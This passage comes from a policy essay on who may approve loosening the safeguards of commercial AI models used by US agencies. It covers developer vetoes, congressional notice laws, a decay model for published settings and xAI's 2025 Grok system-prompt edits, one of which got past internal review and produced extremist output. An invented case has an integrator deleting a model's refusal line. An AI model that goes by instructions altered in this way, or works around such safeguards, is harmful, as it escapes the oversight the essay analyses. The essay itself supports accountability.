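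The body would rely mainly on embarrassment, since the company's AI staff would see the yearly count of overrides. Leaders would also have to give 30 days' notice before weakening or abolishing the body, and disclose any unresolved findings with that notice. Turner wanted to prevent a repeat of what happened at Google, which pledged in its 2018 AI principles not to develop AI for weapons, then removed the pledge from its website in February 2025.

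This relies heavily on employees. In 2018 their protests led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and the closing of internal mailing lists have since made organizing harder. The public would see even less than the staff. Legal privilege would protect the body's deliberations, and outsiders would not learn whether Google had a veto, let alone how often it had declined to use it.

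There is no sign that Google adopted any of this, even though Turner had included some provisions, such as the route to the board, so that he could concede them in negotiation. He wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the classified agreement, which Google signed anyway. He has since left the company and published the framework for others to build on.

### The White House accord

Outside auditors could check a developer's decisions more independently than its own employees can. AI companies agreed to such checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies were to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, so the accord covers all four developers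 with Defense Department prototype agreements. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Those standards will largely determine whether the accord covers relaxations for governments. If they required a named executive to approve any loosening of a filter, for any customer, an auditor could pick several government relaxations and check that the executive had signed each one. If they applied only to models on general release, the auditor might never see Claude Gov or a version built for classified networks.

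Even broad standards would meet practical obstacles. The auditor would need security clearances and the government's permission to see the records, and it could not see standing instructions that an agency's own staff had rewritten. The administration spent much of 2026 pressing companies to drop their limits, so it has little reason to make them harder to persuade. An auditor can also only report that a company ignored its own procedure. Unless the standards provide for a veto, the accord would only help a developer that already has one use it carefully.

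### Whether companies have any standing to refuse

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to companies having this power at all. She told The Intercept that it is worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations", including decisions about the guardrails on a state's military use of AI. Unlike Hegseth, she does not want the guardrails gone, but she thinks a state should restrain itself rather than leave that to a supplier. She was also alarmed by the phrase "minimal refusal", which she took to mean few or no safeguards.

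A veto need not relieve the state of that job. Under the draft notice, an official still has to approve each relaxation after taking legal advice. The developer can only decline to relax its own model, and cannot choose a target or give an order. Abolishing the veto would also leave companies with much of the power that troubles Khlaaf, because they decide what a model refuses when they first train it. Her objection is stronger against a company that refuses for commercial or political reasons. Requiring written reasons and setting a deadline would make such refusals easier to expose, and Congress could define the grounds on which a developer may refuse.

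The timing of a refusal matters too. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but objects when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. This suggests a narrower veto, under which a developer could refuse a relaxation before a unit came to rely on it, while the agency still had time to look for another vendor, but could not withdraw one during an operation.

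### Rivals that accept

The other common objection is that one company's refusal changes nothing because a competitor will agree. Events in 2026 largely support this. By May, according to Nolan, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to those Anthropic refused. Each new agreement also made it harder for the next company to refuse, because its leaders could tell their staff that everyone else had signed and that holding out was dangerous.

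A developer's refusal still deprives the government of something useful if the developer's model is better than the alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened to exclude the company. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April, weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. This leverage lasts only as long as the developer's lead, which may be months.

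Developers would have less to fear from rivals if they all had the same veto. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. A law could go further and require an agency to get each supplier's agreement before relaxing that supplier's model, so that no company would lose business merely for having the right to refuse. A company could still lose business if it did refuse, and an agency could always turn to an open-weight model, whose developer has no practical way to refuse. But if the agency had to record each refusal and each change of model, an inspector general could ask why it had switched suppliers right after a refusal.

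### The invented case with a developer veto

In the hypothetical case, the deputy director approves the ranking of 40 foreigners by threat, which then needs the developer's approval. Suppose the model runs in the developer's cloud and a filter blocked the request. A company reviewer with a security clearance asks what the ranking is for. She knows from the company's tests that the model sometimes treats people with similar names as one person, and several of the 40 have such names. She could agree on condition that analysts check each entry against the original reports, and lift the filter for this unit only. She could also refuse, in which case the analysts would continue ranking people by hand.

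Under Turner's rules, the ranking would probably pass, because the 40 are named individuals abroad and the subjects of lawful intelligence work. The network might be the problem, because the rules would prohibit using the model to profile individuals on a network Google could not monitor, however good the unit's reasons. The chief scientist or chief executive could overrule the review body, and the yearly report would include that decision in its count.

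The veto might never come into play if an integrator had installed the model on an isolated network. If the model's refusal came from a line the integrator had put in the standing instructions, the integrator could delete that line at the unit's request, and the developer would not know that its agreement had been needed. If the refusal came from training, the unit would have to wait for a new version or use a rival's model.

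The public would not hear about the ranking in any of these versions. If a reporter later found that the model had ranked a wrongly detained man near the top, she could question the developer as well as the deputy director. A developer that ran the filters in its own cloud would have to defend its agreement or explain how someone had got around it. If the model ran on an isolated network, the developer could truthfully say that it did not know.

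## The case for notifying legislators instead of the public

One line of the draft notice in the case for publication commits the agency to telling two legislative committees, in confidence, about every relaxation it approves. A government that refused to publish its approval chain could still accept that commitment. Supporters of notifying only legislators would make it a legal duty and drop the public notice.

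Members of Congress may see classified material because of their office, and their committees employ staff with security clearances. A confidential notice could therefore include everything that a published chain of authorization leaves out. For example, a committee could learn that a model now ranks foreigners by threat, which unit requested it, and what the lawyers advised. Foreign intelligence services would see none of this, or even the yearly counts that might point to a new campaign.

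Confidential notice to legislators also fits Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's principle that elected leaders should control the military, since legislators are elected too. Every committee has members from the party that does not hold the White House. The secretary cannot dismiss legislators, and unlike a developer, they do not depend on his department for revenue. They can also compare agencies and suppliers, while a developer sees at most its own contracts.

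How much this is worth depends on what officials must tell Congress, when they must tell it, and what members can then do.

### What existing notice laws require

Congress already requires confidential or partly confidential notice of several kinds of national security decisions. The table lists the laws closest to a duty to report relaxations. Directive 3000.09 is the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. The congressional defense committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

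| Law | What triggers notice | Deadline | Who hears | Form and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions (50 U.S.C. 3093) | The president approves a covert action or significantly changes one | As soon as possible, and before the action starts | House and Senate intelligence committees | Written; the president may tell only eight leaders, or give notice late with reasons |
| Use of force (50 U.S.C. 1549) | A change to the legal and policy frameworks for using military force | 30 days after the change | Eight committees, four in each chamber | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex; no exceptions |
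| Fiscal 2024 defense act, section 251 | The defense secretary modifies Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the change | Congressional defense committees | A briefing |
| Fiscal 2025 defense act, section 1066 | None; the report is annual | December 31 each year, 2025 to 2029 | Congressional defense committees | A list of approvals, waivers and systems under review |
| Fiscal 2026 defense act, section 1061 (10 U.S.C. 130g) | Any waiver under Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the waiver | Congressional defense committees | Written and unclassified, with an optional classified annex |

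### Covert actions

A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must first sign a written *finding* that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write one, someone must record the president's decision when it is made and produce the finding within 48 hours. The finding must list every agency that will participate significantly. It cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute, and it generally cannot approve an action that has already happened.

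The president must then report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", he may instead tell only eight people, often called the Gang of Eight. They are the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. He must give them written reasons for excluding the others. The other committee members learn that a finding exists and receive a general description of it. After 180 days, he must let all of them see it or explain again why he will not.

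The president can also skip advance notice. He must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he waited, but the law does not set a number of days.

This law could cover a relaxation if an approved covert action already used an AI model. For example, an agency might lift a limit so that the model could pose as a foreign citizen online. The president would have to notify the committees if lifting the limit was a "significant change" to the action or a "significant undertaking" under the earlier finding. In judging whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider, among other things, whether it puts lives at risk or requires wider authority for the agency.

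Most relaxations would fall outside the law, because it excludes traditional military activities and activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. The unit that wants to rank 40 foreigners by threat could rely on the second exclusion. A neighboring section of the U.S. Code requires the president to keep the intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities in general, including significant planned ones. But an agency might reasonably decide that changing a filter was not significant.

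Under the same section, the committees do not have to approve an activity before it begins. They can still pressure an agency through its budget, because an intelligence agency may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied funds.

### The rules on using force

The notice duty for military force covers rules rather than operations, so it is a better model for reporting changes to an approval chain. Under the U.S. Code, the president has 30 days to report any change to the "legal and policy frameworks" for using force and for related national security operations, and must include the legal, factual and policy reasons for the change. The notice goes to the armed services, appropriations, foreign affairs and intelligence committees of each chamber.

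Congress also requires an annual report by March 1, and since 2019 the president has had to publish the unclassified part when he submits it. That part must list every change from the past year and the reasons for it. The public is therefore supposed to learn about each change too, though it may wait more than a year, while legislators hear within 30 days.

A new rule on who may relax the behavior of a model that helps choose targets could count as a change to these frameworks. But the law doesn't define them, so the administration could also call the rule a software change. It would have more trouble avoiding a report if the model's ranking became one of the criteria for whom the military may lawfully target, because the annual report must cover changes to those criteria.

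This statute weakens the argument for telling only legislators. Congress decided the government could publish changes to its rules on force, which are at least as sensitive as a list of the offices that may approve relaxed AI behavior.

### The autonomous weapons directive

Congress has expanded its access to decisions under Directive 3000.09 in three annual defense acts, starting with information about changes to the directive itself. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon had not confirmed whether any weapon was going through the directive's review process, and that lawmakers wanted a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The secretary must describe the change and explain the reasons for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

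A year later Congress asked about particular weapons. DefenseScoop (2024) described the annual report as a list of lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials had approved, that had received a waiver of the review, or that were still under review, with dates for the approvals and waivers. The committees might therefore not learn of a January waiver until December. The fiscal 2026 act shortened that wait to 30 days. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* requires each notice to give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is likely to last.

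Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found in *The NDAA*, a commentary for LawAI, that the newest rule does not require the department to tell the committees if it extends a waiver past the expected date. They suggest requiring notice of extensions and regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

The wording may leave another gap. The duty to notify Congress applies to a waiver "under" the directive, which most naturally means one that the deputy defense secretary grants for an urgent military need. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive rules that do not come from statute. If the board used its own authority to set the directive aside, officials could argue that they owed Congress no notice. A statute that required notice of any departure from the directive would remove that argument.

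The directive applies only to weapons and excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover a language model that ranks people for an analyst. But the limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract depends partly on department policy, so a change to the directive might also loosen that limit, although the company disputes this. The committees would be due a briefing within 30 days of such a change, even if nobody wrote the law with AI contracts in mind.

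This could happen soon. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to Basumallik and colleagues. If Hegseth met that deadline, he owed the defense committees a briefing by early October.

### How notice has worked in practice

Notice to legislators has often reached too few people, with too little information to be useful. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who described the notices of an earlier period as oral and often cursory. Those notices went only to the committees' leaders and one or two senior staff members. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) describes some notifications as briefings "without any written record or notetaking". Relaxations of AI behavior would be particularly hard to oversee this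 way, because each might seem harmless and a member without notes would struggle to see their combined effect over several years.

In 1986 the executive withheld information about a covert operation from Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had an informal agreement with CIA director William Casey about how he would report covert actions. That year they added a promise of notice before the United States first supplied significant military equipment in an ongoing operation. They reportedly signed this addition months after President Reagan had secretly authorized a missile transfer to Iran. Congress learned of the Iran operation only that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed it.

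Congress wrote the current covert-action section in 1991. In 2010 it added requirements that the president give notice in writing, reconsider limited notice after 180 days, and record which members were told about a finding and when. An official can still break these rules, but would have more trouble claiming later that he had told Congress.

Even a prompt notice may be of little use to a member who cannot discuss it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, attended a briefing on a secret program that monitored communications without warrants. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, let alone endorse it. A senator who hears that an agency has raised the threshold on a classifier would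 have the same difficulty without someone who could ask what the classifier used to stop and how often it had been wrong.

A member who does understand a program may be unable to warn anyone about it. Senator Ron Wyden, who also served on the intelligence committee, said in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government had used that interpretation to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the collection in 2015. The committees had known for years, but the law changed only after the public found out. This is the most troubling precedent for relying on legislators to stand in for the public.

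Private objections from legislators sometimes work. Time magazine reported in 2004 that the Bush administration had scaled back a covert plan to influence Iraq's coming election after lawmakers objected, including Nancy Pelosi, who as House minority leader was one of the eight leaders told about the most sensitive operations. Nobody can count such cases reliably, because an operation that legislators talk a president out of usually stays secret. The known cases therefore probably understate how effective notifying legislators is.

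The Iraq plan was a single decision that had not yet taken effect, and a politician could judge it without technical help. The surveillance programs were technical, continued for years and were already running when most members heard about them. A relaxation is more likely to resemble the surveillance programs, so notice would have a better chance of changing it if it came early and reached staff who understood the model.

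### What Congress was considering in late 2026

Congress would most likely create a new duty to notify legislators through the annual defense bill, which it almost always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027 by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Washington Sun reported in December that lawmakers were still deciding what to put in the bill, including stricter controls on chip exports.

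Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees many parts of both versions as an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. She notes that the Senate version has many reporting requirements and restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress received a briefing about a laboratory project. Two other sections would limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, who had to set up the Barrier Removal Board. Their headings do not mention AI, but the same penalty could enforce a duty to report relaxations by giving officials a personal reason to send the notice on time.

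The House and Senate versions both address autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House version would give the department a year to update its policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorize, supervise and end a use of force. The Senate version is more detailed but does not mention the directive's existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether waivers would still be allowed. The LawAI comparison also describes provisions on AI incidents, AI agents and procurement, but none that would require notice when an official relaxes a model's behavior.

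#### Gillibrand's June bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill in June that comes closer. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require written approval from an under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior before the department put a "high-consequence" use of AI into operation. These would include support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, some cyber operations and analysis of people inside the United States.

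The secretary would have to notify both armed services committees 15 days before the first operational deployment of each category of high-consequence AI. The notice would describe the system's purpose, testing and main safeguards, and identify the "accountable human decision-makers and operators". In extraordinary circumstances the secretary could send the notice within 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation.

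This would show legislators much of an approval chain, but only once for each category. Suppose the committees learned in March that the department would soon use language models to recommend targets, with a filter that stopped the models from ranking named people. If an under secretary had the filter removed in June, the bill's 15-day rule would not require a second notice. The committees would be relying on an outdated description of the safeguards, possibly until the department's annual briefing on how it was carrying out the law.

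The bill also requires notice of incidents, including the "unauthorized alteration" of system prompts (standing instructions) and safety filters. A company with a covered contract would report an alteration to the under secretary for research and engineering within 72 hours of discovering it. The secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress might therefore hear about it if a colonel had an aide secretly delete a line from a model's instructions, but this part of the bill would not apply if an authorized official approved the deletion.

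Even the colonel's case would depend on an approval chain. Without a rule on who may change standing instructions, the department could argue that the colonel had the authority and that there was no incident to report.

Gillibrand's bill would require more than notice for most autonomous weapons. It would prohibit them, with exceptions for uses such as intercepting missiles. To field a prohibited weapon, the department would need Congress to pass a resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. To speed up the vote, the bill would limit committee consideration to 20 days and Senate debate to 10 hours. Using this procedure every time a filter is relaxed would be far too slow, but Congress might want it for relaxing a few limits, such as those on surveillance of Americans.

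#### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more, and it is mainly about spies, thieves and unsafe models. As Vincent describes it, the companies would report:

- their policies, practices and security measures for their models
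- who has access to a model's weights and training
- suspected incidents, including theft, sabotage and unauthorized access
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting

They would report security incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours and serious flaws or worrying behavior within seven days. They would also certify at least every 90 days that their earlier information was still accurate and complete.

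These reports would go to the Defense Department, and Vincent does not describe any duty to pass them on to Congress. The bill would therefore do little to help legislators oversee the department, though it would help the department oversee its suppliers. If a developer relaxed a model at the department's request, the department would already know most of what was in the report. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that requires the department to send the committees a list of approved relaxations every 90 days, on the same schedule as the certifications.

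A similar proposal, an amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the secretary issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats and espionage.

#### Pressure from outside and a new majority

Advocacy groups have also tried to use the defense bill. Axios reported in April that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute wants more transparency about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to examine an AI system thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract for it. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for the fiscal 2027 bill to include robust guardrails to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

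None of the statutes or bills described here would specifically require officials to tell Congress when they approve relaxed behavior in a commercial model. They cover related events, such as a waiver for a weapon, the first use of a new kind of system, or tampering with a filter.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then will lapse, so Gillibrand and Banks would have to reintroduce theirs, with Gillibrand now in the majority. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Trump could still veto a notice law, but he would find it harder to veto a defense bill that contained one.

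Existing laws already require most notices to go to members of both parties, so the new majority will not change who receives them. But it will change the committee chairs, who decide what to investigate and, under the covert-action statute, receive the signed copy of each finding. From January the chairs will belong to the party opposing the president, so they will have more reason to ask awkward questions. They may also have more reason to use what they learn for partisan purposes, which officials could cite as grounds for telling them less.

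The chairs will have questions to ask immediately. Under the fiscal 2026 act, a Defense Department committee on the future of advanced AI must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The department was due to set up this committee in April, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had. The department did not have to tell Congress or the public when it did. A separate team must write a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models, and must brief the defense committees within 30 days of reaching major milestones. Without passing a new law, members could ask that team whether its process will cover relaxations.

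### Writing a notice duty for relaxations

A law requiring officials to notify legislators of relaxations could borrow most of its wording from existing laws and proposals. Each notice could give the reason for the relaxation, a description of it and its expected duration, as in the waiver rule for autonomous weapons. The law could take the written record and the 180-day review from the covert-action statute, and 15 days' advance notice, with an exception for emergencies, from Gillibrand's June bill. It would also need to cover extensions, as Basumallik and colleagues suggest for weapons waivers, so that officials could not renew a temporary relaxation indefinitely without telling legislators.

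Congress would have to decide which relaxations to include. The imaginary agency in the draft notice approved 26 in a year. If 20 agencies did the same, the committees would receive 520 notices a year, and their staff might stop reading them carefully. Officials could send a separate notice for each relaxation that affects targeting, detention or information about Americans, and put the rest on a quarterly list. An agency that chose the category itself would be tempted to put its most embarrassing relaxation on the quarterly list, so the law should define the categories and let the inspector general check how the agency applied them.

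The choice of committees matters too. Gillibrand's June bill would send its notices of new deployments and incidents only to the armed services committees. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, but the intelligence committees know its work best. A defense statute would not cover civilian agencies that buy AI through the General Services Administration. The law on the use of force avoids some of these problems by requiring notice to four committees in each chamber, but this gives more people a chance to leak.

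Supporters of full government control could object that legislators would interfere in operations. Notice alone would give legislators little power to interfere, because they could not block a relaxation and an emergency exception would let a unit act before notifying them. Supporters of publication would object that Congress might be told everything and do nothing, as it did for years with the phone records. Legislators could partly address this objection by publishing a yearly count of the notices they received and how many were late, which would reveal less than an agency's own figures. But they would still control how much the public heard about their own inaction.

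### The invented case with notice to Congress

Suppose the deputy director agrees to let the model rank the 40 foreigners by threat, and the law requires 15 days' notice to the intelligence committees before the change. A Senate staff member with a technical background reads the notice and asks for the model's test results, which show that it sometimes confuses people with similar names. The committee's chair and senior minority member ask the deputy director to have analysts check every entry against the original reports. He could refuse, but the committee helps decide his agency's budget, so he agrees. The analysts spend the 15 days ranking people by hand.

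If the law instead allowed notice up to 30 days after the change, the analysts could start immediately. By the time the staff member read the notice, the model would have finished the ranking and other officials might have acted on it. A harmless man ranked near the top could already be under surveillance or in jail. The committee could still ask the agency to recheck the list and press the deputy director not to renew the relaxation after 180 days.

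An emergency exception would let the unit act almost as quickly as it could if notice always came afterward. If one of the 40 seemed about to carry out an attack, the unit could change the filter immediately and tell the committees within 48 hours. The unit would have no good reason to delay notice for a ranking that the analysts repeat every month.

Either arrangement would work much worse if the agency told only the eight leaders and barred them from consulting staff. The senators might hear that the model now "supports threat prioritization" and not know to ask about names.

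The deadline could also determine who reads the notice. If the deputy director lifted the limit on December 20, 2026, a notice due within 30 days could arrive as late as January 19, after the new majority took over. With 15 days' advance notice, the outgoing Republican chairs would receive it in early December. The senior Democrats would see it too, but could not call a hearing on their own.

The public would not hear about the ranking in either case. If a reporter later discovered that the agency had wrongly detained one of the 40, committee members might be unable to confirm that they had known about the ranking. Those who had not objected would also have a reason to keep that secret.

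## Whether the power to change settings matters more than the settings

Supporters of the draft notice need to explain why it is useful to know who may relax a model's behavior without knowing its settings. Their best argument is that the power to change settings outlasts any particular setting. Lawyers have made the same kind of argument about ordinary rules for more than three centuries.

### The argument from law

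In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished *primary rules* from *secondary rules*. Primary rules, such as a ban on theft, tell people what to do or not to do. Secondary rules are about primary rules, and include *rules of change*, which give a person or body the power to make new primary rules and repeal old ones. Hart imagined a small community that had only primary rules. Its members could not settle disagreements about what the rules were or deliberately change outdated ones, and nobody had the authority to decide whether someone had broken a rule. He thought a community acquired a legal system when it added secondary rules to remedy these defects.

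A setting that stops a model from ranking people by threat resembles what Hart calls a primary rule, and an approval chain resembles what he calls a rule of change. Someone who knows the setting but not the approval chain cannot tell how easily an official could remove the setting. Hart's account also helps explain why the draft notice would be more useful to officials than to voters. He argues that a legal system can exist if ordinary citizens mostly obey the primary rules, but its officials have to accept the secondary rules, such as rules of change, as shared standards for their own work.

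Hart's theory supports the claim that nobody fully understands a set of rules without knowing who can change it, but he did not make the stronger claim that rules of change matter more. He called secondary rules "parasitic" on primary ones, because a power to change rules has no point unless there are rules to change.

King James II of England, a Catholic, claimed the power to *suspend* an act of Parliament, so that it applied to no one, or to *dispense* with it for a particular person. He used the dispensing power to let Sir Edward Hales, also a Catholic, serve as a colonel, although the Test Act barred Catholics from such posts. Hales's coachman then sued him in an arranged case, and in 1686 eleven of twelve judges upheld the dispensation. James had already dismissed several judges who disagreed with him. In 1687 he suspended the penal laws on religion so that Catholics and Protestant dissenters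 could worship freely.

After James fled, Parliament declared in the Bill of Rights of 1689 that suspending laws without its consent was illegal, and condemned dispensing with laws "as it hath been assumed and exercised of late". In the same year it passed the Toleration Act, which gave most Protestant dissenters, but not Catholics, much the same freedom of worship that James had offered both groups. The rules for those dissenters hardly changed, but the king could no longer grant or withdraw that freedom alone.

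The king's powers to suspend laws and to dispense with them both have close counterparts in AI. An agency suspends a rule when it turns off a refusal for all its staff, and dispenses with the rule when it gives one unit a waiver. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, which is roughly the limit Parliament wanted to place on the king.

The dispute of 1689 was about who should hold a power. James's claim to that power was already public, since he had ordered the clergy to read his declaration aloud in church. The precedent therefore supports publishing an approval chain only indirectly, in that people must know a power exists before they can contest it.

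In *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Columbia Law Review, 2013), David Barron and Todd Rakoff defend a modern power similar to the dispensing power. Congress has increasingly let agencies set aside central parts of its statutes, including the No Child Left Behind Act on schools and the Affordable Care Act on health insurance. Barron and Rakoff call this *big waiver*, to distinguish it from small exemptions for hardship. They think it lets Congress write detailed rules without being stuck with them once they are out of date. Unlike under James II, the legislature grants the power and can attach conditions to it.

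The online law journal Jotwell's review of the article begins with a dispute from 2012. The Obama administration invited states to apply for waivers from some federal welfare requirements, provided they had other programs for getting poor people into work. Mitt Romney's presidential campaign accused Obama of gutting the law. Romney could make that charge before any state had received a waiver because the administration had announced who could grant one and on what terms.

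Barron and Rakoff treat waivers as a normal part of government, which gives some support to officials who want to relax AI models. Their argument also depends on Congress being able to judge a waiver against the rule it wrote. With an approval chain for AI, that comparison would be impossible if the model's ordinary settings were also secret, as they are for much of Claude Gov.

### How long a published description stays true

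A simple calculation makes the claim about durability more precise. Suppose an agency changes an AI model's settings at a steady average rate of *r* times a year, and each change is independent of the last. If we divide *t* years into *n* short intervals, the chance of a change in any one interval is about *rt/n*, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − *rt/n*)^*n*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rt*), the probability that a description of the settings published at the start is still accurate after *t* years.

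| Changes per year | Still true after one month | After three months | After one year | Time until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% | 3 weeks |
| 4 | 72% | 37% | 2% | 9 weeks |
| 1 | 92% | 78% | 37% | 8 months |
| 0.1 (one in ten years) | 99% | 98% | 90% | 7 years |

If settings change four times a year and the agency describes them once a year, the description will be accurate on about 25% of days. Describing them monthly would raise that to 85%. If an approval chain changes once in ten years, an annual description of it would be accurate on about 95% of days.

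One change in ten years is a plausible rate for a settled institution. The Defense Department issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. But the department must now review the directive every year, and GSA rewrote its AI clause twice between March and October. An approval chain that changed once a year on average would have a 37% chance of staying the same until the next annual report. Approval chains for AI may not last as long as their supporters hope, at least for the next few years.

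The rate for settings is harder to estimate, because many changes are trivial. The software developer Simon Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes an instruction to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, not to talk about goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they are relevant. Deleting it would make a published copy of the instructions inaccurate without affecting anyone's rights. So *r* should count only changes that affect what a model refuses or allows. If an agency edits its instructions 40 times a year and one edit in ten does this, *r* is four.

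How often settings change also depends on the layer. A citizen would learn more from the text of a contractual ban that lasts five years than from the job title of the person who could amend it. But if staff rewrite standing instructions every few weeks, a published copy would soon mislead her, and the name of the responsible office would be more useful. Legislators drafting a statute for the next decade also have more reason to care about the office, since they cannot know what the settings will be.

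The model leaves out some reasons to disclose the settings. It assumes that an agency publishes descriptions at intervals, but if the agency announced every change as it happened, its description would never be out of date, however large *r* was. Old settings also remain useful as a record. If the intelligence unit's model put a harmless man near the top of its list in January, he needs to know how the model worked in January, and a dated log would still be accurate years later.

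A published chain of authority is worth having if it stays accurate over time and is specific enough to identify an office. The statement that Congress can change any of these rules will probably be true for decades, but it would not help a reporter find out who removed a filter.

### The changes to Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides the best public record of how quickly settings can change and who notices. It answers questions publicly on the social network X, so ordinary users saw the effects when its settings changed.

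In the first episode, in February 2025, Grok briefly stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI admitted a change to Grok's standing instructions and attributed it to a former OpenAI employee. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, wrote that the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

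In the early hours of May 14, someone changed Grok's instructions again, and it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. This continued for several hours, and it was users who spotted it, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI called the change unauthorized. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made it got around xAI's existing review process for such edits.

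xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. IT-Online quotes its assurance that the public could give feedback on "every prompt change that we make to Grok". In effect, xAI offered the public the settings and kept the approval chain to itself.

The promise failed its first serious test within two months. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI released an update that restored discarded instructions. Grok made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Chan's paper for GovAI describes this as another unauthorized change, but in the passage that Engadget quotes,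 xAI describes a coding error and does not accuse anyone of acting without permission.

xAI blamed several lines for the July comments, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are "politically correct". That text does not appear in the history of instructions that xAI had published, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. Two days earlier, Willison had read the published instructions and guessed that a different line was responsible. The public record had misled a careful reader because it was incomplete.

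Publishing the instructions would also not have revealed changes made outside them. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the instructions had not changed. The company might have retrained the model or adjusted its outputs in some other way. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such methods.

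About a year after xAI set up its public collection of instructions, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a listing on a site that tracks software projects, showed that the collection had not been updated for six months. xAI may have left the instructions alone, but more likely it changed them and stopped posting the new versions. An outsider could not tell which from the collection.

A published approval chain would have made it easier to check xAI's claim that the May change was unauthorized, because the company had not said publicly who could authorize such changes. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had often promoted similar claims about South Africa. If xAI's rules had let him alter the instructions alone, the same edit could have been permitted or prohibited depending on whether he requested it. Publishing the approval chain would not have stopped the person who evaded review in May, nor would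 it have prevented a coding error.

These episodes are an imperfect guide to government systems, where the users are officials on a secret network that outsiders can't access. X's users noticed the May change because Grok was answering questions about dogs with remarks about South Africa. If an agency quietly loosened a filter on targeting questions, its analysts would find the model more helpful and might have no reason to report the change.

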